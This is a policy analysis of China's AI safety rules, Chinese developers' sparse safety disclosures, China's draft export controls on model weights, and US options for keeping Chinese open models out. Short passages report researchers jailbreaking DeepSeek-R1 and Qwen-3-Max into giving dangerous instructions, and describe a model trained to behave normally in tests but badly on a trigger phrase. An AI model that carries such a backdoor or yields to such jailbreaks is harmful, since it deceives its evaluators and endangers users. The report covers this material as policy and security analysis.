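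The most detailed Chinese document on frontier risk is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models. The two organisations tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework, using UK AISI's Inspect software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how closely the work matched British and American evaluations.

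However, no company has to submit its models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. The laboratory would also be evaluating its competitors. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reported that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to UK AISI, was not set up to test frontier models. Companies that want an outside check can register for assessments by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

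### The duties side by side

The table compares the Chinese rules with the American state laws and the EU's AI Act. Most of the Chinese duties in it have no compute threshold, unlike the American and European ones.

| Duty | China | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Not required | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Must assess and reduce systemic risks, with no general duty to publish the plan |
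| Dangerous-capability tests | Not required. The assessment before launch mainly concerns content | Large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model | Required |
| Incident reporting | Four hours for relatively serious cybersecurity incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Serious incidents |
| Outside audit | Second expert review for some high-risk research. Other outside testing is voluntary | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
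| Whistleblower protection | None specific to AI developers in the rules above | California protects employees who report catastrophic risks | The general EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
| Approval before release | Filing and assessment for services offered to the public in China | None. New York and Illinois require large developers to register | None |
| Penalties | Removal of services, official summonses and administrative penalties | Up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

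China's rules are stricter before a launch. New York's registration mostly collects details about the company, while a Chinese provider must show that its service is secure and can lose the service if it doesn't file. If an American state passed a similar law, the industry would probably call it a licensing regime.

China's rules are weaker on catastrophic risk. A chatbot that criticised the Communist Party would have trouble passing the Chinese assessment, but a model with a hidden ability to design pathogens might pass if it answered the test questions acceptably. In California, a large developer would have to assess that ability and publish a summary.

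The newest Chinese rules follow the same pattern. Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer AI companions have had to get parental consent for users under 14, and they may not offer virtual partners to minors. In November the National Data Bureau proposed that AI companies take reasonable measures to prevent output that endangers national security, invades privacy or infringes copyright. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that companies that took such measures could face reduced or no liability. That would give them a reason to take precautions, but the proposal covers what a model generates, which the developer of an open model can't control once others run it.

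Officials' priorities explain some of this. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He concluded that Beijing was unlikely to support proposals about losing control of AI, and that cooperation against criminals using AI for hacking or biological weapons had better prospects. His co-author Triolo, who also attended, thought Chinese views had changed a lot in a year. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* reports that Xi's speech there contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but cautions that Chinese leaders may not share the worries of foreign safety researchers.

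### What Chinese developers publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published a count of the safety results that Chinese developers disclose. Its researchers listed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For each model they searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a safety result.

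They found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 models. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

To count, a disclosure had to give a number or a substantive finding about a named model, for example on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the company had tested the model or trained it to be safe didn't count. Neither did a result for a different size or version in the same family, so a company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one out of ten. Chinese developers release many variants, and the 857 included 116 research models, so 3.6% probably understates how much they disclose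 about their flagships. SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety, because the companies name and count versions differently.

The report also gave no figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, so they would probably do better on flagships, but nobody has counted all their smaller releases in the same way. A missing result doesn't show that a company skipped the test, because Chinese rules require developers to satisfy a regulator before a public launch but not to publish the results. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and tries to attack its own models, but Arab 48 points out that this description isn't a result that outsiders can match to a release.

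In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Chinese companies also did worst in the areas where Chinese law requires least. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The table, from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), shows seven of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
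|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | C- | F | D- |
| xAI (US) | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which includes benchmarks of harmful answers, watermarking and privacy. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which mostly concerns tests for dangerous abilities. The experts wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than their own leadership, and called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". None of the three had published a safety framework, and the experts told each to set up a whistleblower policy.

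The grades are limited evidence. The institute stopped collecting information on 3 June 2026, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its survey, so it graded the other two on public material alone. Strict laws at home don't guarantee a good grade. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest frontier rules in the table of duties. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

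Other evidence suggests that heavy content regulation hasn't produced strong protection against misuse. In December 2025, researchers at the China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and poisons, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. They tested DeepSeek on the company's website, where its extra safeguards should have been active. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* adds that DeepSeek's own technical papers reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

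There have been signs of improvement since then. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which independently tests models through its monitoring platform, found that safeguards against misuse were getting better but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Chinese researchers also publish many technical papers on safety. Concordia's database lists more than 700 from April 2023 to November 2025, though few of them would help a buyer learn about a particular commercial model.

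Chinese laboratories say American policy is partly to blame. Several people Graylin spoke to argued that a company short of computing power will test less thoroughly, and that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. This argument suits companies that want more chips, and a published framework or a whistleblower policy needs hardly any computing power. Tests of dangerous abilities do need some, particularly long simulated attacks on networks.

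Companies have sometimes done more than the rules require. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company chose the length of the delay, and none of the binding rules described here would have required one.

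## Is China restricting the export of its own models?

China has begun to control which AI models leave the country, though none of the measures in force would stop a company from publishing one. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the largest models, to the country's list of controlled exports. They also required companies to start registering exports of these technologies that day. These measures apply directly to models that foreigners download, which China's domestic rules on filing and labelling hardly affect.

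### Prohibited and restricted technologies

The list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, dates from 2001. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and a company needs a licence to export a restricted one. Companies can export other technologies freely once they have registered the contract, as the Commerce Ministry explained when it last revised the list, in July 2025. The catalogue doesn't describe how officials review licence applications, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

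Some AI technology was already on the list. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026) explains that in August 2020 the ministries restricted exports of technology for recommending content to individual users. At the time, the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

The October draft, Announcement 48, covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power, and five concern medicine and biology. The ministries would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The prohibited group includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law), and powerful agents designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core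 government work. The restricted group includes AI-assisted searches for software flaws, designs for advanced AI chips, and the core technology of large models.

### Which large models would need a licence?

The core technology of a large model includes its weights, its source code, its architecture and the methods for training and running it efficiently. It also includes key checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A licence would be necessary if the model met any of these tests:

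- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it is at a "global leading level", which means ranking in the world's top ten

Press accounts disagree about whether these tests apply to every model. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes restrictions on models that are trained on "important data" and also pass the size or ranking test. Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. But *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists models trained on such data as a separate group. If Bloomberg were right, a developer could avoid the restriction by keeping important data out of its training set.

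The annex to the announcement supports the second account. ChinaTalk (2026) found that a model is restricted if it meets any one of the three tests. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also treats the tests as alternatives and describes training on important data as a separate ground for restriction, with its own exemptions. One exemption applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total training data and the developer meets several safety conditions. Another applies if the data is lawfully public. The firm warns that neither exempts a model restricted on other grounds. A model trained entirely on public web pages would therefore still need a licence if it had 2 trillion parameters.

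### Applying the tests

The compute limit is the same as California's, so no Chinese model released by 20 October seems to have passed it.

The parameter test covers more models. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Chinese developers often build models like K3, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time. This saves computing power, so counting training operations greatly understates the models' size.

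However, a developer could keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters. The limit would probably still matter soon. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass 2 trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

The ranking test is the broadest and vaguest. The ranking can concern overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to do it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but it reached the top three on leading benchmarks, according to Shen (2026), so it would have qualified. If officials accepted the marketplace OpenRouter as a measure of use, the five Chinese models that led it in July would have qualified too. A developer could also need a licence because its model ranked among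 the ten safest.

A smaller model with no such ranking would remain free to export. According to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026), China Telecom trained its open-weight model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips, and the model has 285 billion parameters, of which it activates 17 billion at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, its first stage of training would have needed almost 1,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 60 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

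### What the draft leaves out

The draft excludes technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. Kimi K3 passes the parameter test, but Moonshot published its weights in July, so anyone can still download and copy them. Moonshot hasn't published everything it used to make K3, and it would still need a licence to export any training code or checkpoints it has kept private.

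For models that aren't public, whether providing them to foreigners is an export depends on how they go abroad. The Commerce Ministry's questions and answers of 16 October define an export as the transfer of restricted technology from China to a place outside it. A foreign customer who uses a model through an app receives only its answers, so this isn't an export.

| What the developer does with a covered model | Proposed treatment |
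|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Not an export of the model |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, which can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign company to run | Export, with an ordinary licence |

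The ministry says that a company would normally receive an automatic licence as soon as it applied. The licence would also be available for joint research abroad, making chips at foreign factories and work on international standards. The ministry promises further help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, when they share technology or train each other's specialists.

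The draft may affect foreign cloud companies most. Z.ai already offers models through Amazon's cloud. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that the new requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships for the most capable open-weight models. He also said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

If clearance is as quick as the ministry suggests, though, a developer could publish its weights under an automatic licence, and anyone, including Amazon, could then download them. The ordinary licence would therefore matter mainly to a developer that wanted a foreign partner to run its model without publishing the weights. The automatic licence depends on the final text, and officials could narrow it later.

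The boundary for on-device models is also vague. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to assume that labeling a model "on-device" makes it exempt, since the ministry has not said how much a developer must shrink a model to qualify.

### The registration duty

From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

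ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a registration system. It interprets the rule on foreign control as a response to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and the Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, officials could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, even if the company had already moved abroad.

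Exporters must state the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also has a space for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list.

The state broadcaster's social media account Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, so both finished within six days of the rule taking effect. The report, carried in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, does not name the models.

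Beijing now receives notice before a covered model leaves the developer's hands, which American officials don't receive for Chinese models. But Chinese officials would learn little about a model's dangers from the notice, because the company doesn't have to include any safety test results.

### Changes in what firms release

Several Chinese developers became more cautious at about the same time. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, so users could not download or customise the full version. By then Tencent and Moonshot had released Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with weaker hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson describe these models as following the government's proposal, but it is less clear that the proposal caused the changes.

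The draft gives developers a strong reason to weaken hacking ability in particular. Restricted technology can be exported with a licence, but prohibited technology cannot be exported at all, and a developer would not want officials to decide that its open model contained technology for generating malicious code. The companies also had early warning, because the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about foreign users downloading model weights, according to OODA Loop's summary of the discussions, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

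The timing suggests that the draft was not the main cause. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the announcement. If it left cybersecurity data out of the model's training from the start, it must have decided to do so before the announcement. Z.ai took its precautions with GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Other government signals may also have mattered. In early November, an official at the main economic planning agency said the agency was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

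Developers also had their own reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon be capable enough that their hacking abilities, and then their biological abilities, could do harm. Another reason was CrowdStrike's finding in October that hackers were using DeepSeek's model.

The draft explains Alibaba's decision least well. An automatic licence would have allowed Alibaba to publish the weights, and the company had kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed earlier in the year. Alibaba may instead want customers to pay for the strongest version through its cloud. For Tencent and Moonshot, the draft probably reinforced a change that was already under way.

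Weakening a model also removes only part of the danger. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

### Why Beijing is doing this

The ministry says its aim is to prevent misuse, warning that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. Foreign analysts had expected such a step. In July Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China might judge its open models too dangerous to release as they approached the abilities of Claude Mythos.

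This explains the prohibition on malicious code well, but the rest of the draft less well. The automatic licence would let through the kind of release that worries safety researchers most, without any test of what the model can do. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. A rule against misuse would not normally lapse for that reason, because a model that can hack a hospital is just as dangerous to the hospital after better models exist.

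Protecting intellectual property is a more plausible reason for the restrictions on large models. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that regulators were asking in July how to stop Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology. The draft covers unpublished training methods and sales of companies, through which a developer could still lose secrets after publishing its weights. But a government concerned only with intellectual property would be unlikely to approve the free publication of weights automatically.

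The two motives also overlap in official thinking. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

Other commentators see the draft as a bargaining tool. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is still allowing the supply of open models while making clear that it can shut it off. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News presented the draft as retaliation for American chip controls. Most of the catalogue's recent additions have been technologies in which China dominates production, such as those for rare earths, magnets and batteries. *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (The Star, 2026) reported that in June a team of Chinese researchers drafted a list of 63 technologies that China could restrict, based partly on patent records. No public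 evidence connects that list with the October draft, and the ministry says that the revision isn't aimed at any country.

Model weights would give Beijing less leverage than rare earths do. A factory that loses its supply of magnets eventually stops, but a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it indefinitely. Beijing could withhold only future models, which would matter most to companies that need regular upgrades. Doing so would also hurt Chinese developers, who have won foreign customers through openness. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that in July people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls. The automatic licence may be partly a result of such warnings.

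The draft as a whole seems best explained by a desire to protect technology, and a few of its prohibitions by concern about misuse. Leverage may be more of a by-product, since any licensing system lets officials refuse licenses.

### After the comment period

The public could comment on the draft controls until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described them as a draft two days later. Developers kept publishing smaller models, including Xing4.1-Preview, whose weights were on Hugging Face by 29 November.

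The last revision gives a rough idea of how long adoption could take. The Commerce Ministry proposed new limits on battery technology in January 2025 and took comments until 1 February, according to Fortune (2025). It adopted the revision on 15 July, five and a half months after comments closed. At the same pace, the new catalogue would be adopted at the end of April 2027. It could easily take longer, though, because it would add 40 technologies and the last revision added only one.

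## Can a country keep foreign open-weight models out?

A government that can't make a foreign developer follow its safety rules can try to keep the developer's models out of the country. People who argue about "banning Chinese AI" often confuse four measures. A government can block the foreign company's own app, stop its own officials from using the models, stop domestic cloud companies from offering them, or forbid private people and firms to possess the weights. By the end of November 2026, the United States had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using the products of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, but had not banned Chinese models for anyone else.

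### The company's own app

Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app sends their questions to servers in China. The US Department of Homeland Security also objects that the company collects personal details when people open an account, and that Chinese law gives officials wide access to companies' systems. Blocking the app addresses all of these concerns. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data on privacy grounds.

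American presidents can restrict dealings with foreign companies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). President Trump tried to use the Act against TikTok in 2020, but Stout notes that courts blocked parts of the restrictions because it exempts "informational materials". The Commerce Department can also prohibit technology and services from hostile countries, and in 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans.

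Washington has used neither power against DeepSeek's app, and private businesses and individuals can still use it, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). An app ban would not cover the open weights, which a company can run on its own servers without sending anything to China.

### Government use

Governments have the most control over their own computers. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek in February 2025. In the United States, the Commerce Department, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia kept it off government devices, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

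The strongest American measure so far is a DHS order that requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. It is dated 24 July 2026 and was made public on 19 October. DHS issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky technology from its purchases. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can ask for exceptions and that DHS will review the order every year. National security systems fall under other authorities.

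The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026), so an agency can't keep an American chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that another company trained on R1's answers. Many contractors must now look for DeepSeek in anything they supplied to a civilian agency or used in its contracts, and report what they find within three business days (Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026).

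But the order names only one developer. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that go further than agency-by-agency bans. One in the Senate would have made agencies remove DeepSeek's app and its successors. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It had evidently not become law by November 2026, when the chairmen of two House committees were still recommending a ban on all Chinese models in federal systems.

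### Commercial hosting

Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a host to run it. A government can regulate domestic hosts, although the state laws on frontier developers don't cover them.

The US Commerce Department drafted rules on Chinese open models in supply chains as early as summer 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Officials also considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and legal liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. Neither the rules nor the order had taken effect by the end of November 2026.

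The measures officials mention most in public would do less than their names suggest. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, but doesn't stop Americans from downloading their models. Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, when Z.ai was already on the list.

Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can stop Americans from doing any business with a company. But someone who downloads free weights pays the developer nothing, so there may be little business to stop. Large hosts are more exposed, because Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires them to sign a separate agreement. Sanctions on Moonshot would probably make that agreement illegal, leaving large hosts without a licence, while small ones could carry on.

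### Copies on private machines

A ban on possessing the weights would be the hardest to enforce and to defend in court. Stout points out that American export rules generally don't cover freely published software. An import ban under IEEPA would face the exemption that helped TikTok.

A ban would also raise questions of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are a harder case because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers. A judge might therefore treat the weights as a machine part. The publisher being Chinese wouldn't settle the matter, because Americans also have First Amendment rights as recipients. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it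 would deliver foreign political propaganda.

Even a lawful ban would be easy to evade. A copy of a model can be kept on an offline computer, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, published on 20 November, cites the same difficulty as a reason to act early. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

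A ban would least affect people who intend to break the law. The joint report's foreword describes how an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year and a half earlier to keep official data out of China, but that block did not limit what an attacker could run elsewhere.

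| Measure | Data sent to China | Hidden flaws in domestic products | Dependence on Chinese developers | Attackers with their own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the developer's app | Stops most of it | No effect | Slight reduction | No effect |
| Ban government use | Protects official data | Protects government systems | Reduces it in government | No effect |
| Restrict domestic hosting | Helps if the host is Chinese or passes data on | Reduces them | Reduces it, mainly for firms that can't run models themselves | No effect |
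| Ban private possession | Little further effect | Reduces them if people comply | Reduces it if people comply | Almost no effect |

Hosting limits might still hinder casual criminals, who can't afford the hardware to run a very large model and would lose the most convenient service. But they could move to a host in another country or use a smaller model.

### Washington after Kimi K3

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived an argument about Chinese AI inside the Trump administration. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that there were signs the government could ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that some officials had already tried to do so in practice. The White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a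 ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to a New York Times report described in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

The administration's public position was narrower. In July the Treasury threatened sanctions over distillation, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as defending open models in the same week. This position would let it punish a particular developer without restricting the models American companies rely on.

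The technology industry objected strongly to anything broader. In July, 179 founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open models, including foreign ones. Microsoft, Google and others backed an open letter against regulating open weights. Many signatories had a business interest; Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to such models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The administration backed off for the time being and turned to promoting American open models.

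The Trump administration's AI framework, which followed in August, left out open models. It relies on voluntary cooperation, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

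No general ban has followed. Reuters reported on 18 November that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, and the congressional report two days later didn't call for a general ban either. Its 12 recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. They would also stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for the models. A private company outside those areas could keep using Qwen.

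### The plan to make companies disclose

The proposal Reuters described on 18 November would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it, according to three people. It was unclear whether it had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, welcomed it.

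Disclosure could give customers information they currently can't get. But customers who read that a company uses Qwen still wouldn't know whether guests' messages go to Alibaba, whether the model can issue refunds, or how the company tested it. The plan would also need a rule for models with mixed origins, such as Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi. The House report proposes an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models and other components inside a product. The list would be more useful to a security team than a notice on a website, and it could cover American components too.

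Part of the purpose is to discourage use without banning it. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote in July that the best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. Gao and Huang (2026) quote him in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in Global Times, as evidence that Washington wants to frighten companies off. A Chinese state newspaper has an interest in making that claim, but Ball described the strategy fairly plainly.

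The strategy may already be working. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But it may also have had a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models, had bought the company in August.

Discouraging companies from using foreign open-weight models takes few government resources and doesn't require a law that could fail in court. However, a cautious bank with a good security team might give up a model it could use safely, while a careless start-up might keep using it. Companies also have few rules to follow or challenge, because the threat is mostly uncertainty about future ones.

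### What Airbnb's use of Qwen puts at risk

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. In April 2026 the two committee chairmen wrote to Airbnb, quoted its description of Qwen as "fast and cheap", and raised concerns about its customers' data (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Airbnb told Reuters in November that its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, and that the few Chinese models it uses are all open and accessed only through approved service providers based in the United States.

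If that is accurate, a guest's complaint about a broken boiler goes to an American server and stays there. Blocking Alibaba's own app would not affect Airbnb, and a ban on government use would do so only if Airbnb used Qwen in work for a federal agency. A hosting ban would force Airbnb's providers to withdraw the model. Airbnb would then have to switch models or, if the rule's definition of hosting allowed it, run Qwen on its own machines.

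Running a model on American servers doesn't protect Airbnb against flaws in the model itself, some of which are ordinary software problems. For example, a malicious configuration file could exploit a weakness in the widely used Hugging Face Transformers software to run an attacker's code, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Companies can guard against this by accepting only safe file formats and checking that each file's digital fingerprint matches the original's.

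Those checks don't show what the model learned in training. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally in almost every test but badly when given a particular phrase. The House report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this part of the report vague and thinks the same worry applies to any AI system. He is right that buyers should test American models too, but the Chinese government can put pressure on a Chinese developer, which gives a government agency or a power company a reason to be stricter than Airbnb.

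DoorDash, the food delivery company, handles the problem by treating a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Other software checks those actions before they happen. A badly trained customer service agent could give a customer a bad answer, but it couldn't empty the company's accounts. These checks work equally well against mistakes by an American model.

The committees also worry about dependence, and compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Airbnb looks less dependent than those companies were. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb could keep its current version and choose another model for new work. A company that has built its main product on a Chinese model would find switching harder, and the House report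 estimates that replacing one can take months.

### What a ban would cost

Price is the main reason American companies choose Chinese models. Uren reports the committees' finding that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access online. The committees didn't work out what companies spend when they run open models themselves.

Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, had come to spend more on Anthropic's models than on the combined salaries of more than two dozen employees. Its founder told National Public Radio that moving to DeepSeek's V4 cut the cost of running its AI to a tenth, according to Li's (2026) *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. A company forced to switch back to a much more expensive model might have to charge its customers more or drop the product.

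American open models are only a partial substitute for Chinese ones. Meta has Muse Glimmer, Nvidia has Nemotron and the start-up Reflection AI has Beam, but the House report concludes that no American open model offers the price and performance that customers want. It recommends a national programme to build one, with public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to leading models for training. Uren thinks this is the report's best idea. If the programme succeeded, companies would have less reason to use Chinese models and a ban would harm them less.

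Some supporters of restrictions see cheap Chinese models as a trade problem, with state-backed firms selling below cost to destroy their competitors. Stout answers that this accusation normally requires the seller to have a way to recover its losses later, and that a laboratory giving its models away has no obvious one. The House report argues that Chinese developers have already begun charging, through licences that require large commercial users to negotiate. Both arguments have some force, because new licence terms can raise the price of future models but can't easily raise the price of a model people have already downloaded on free terms.

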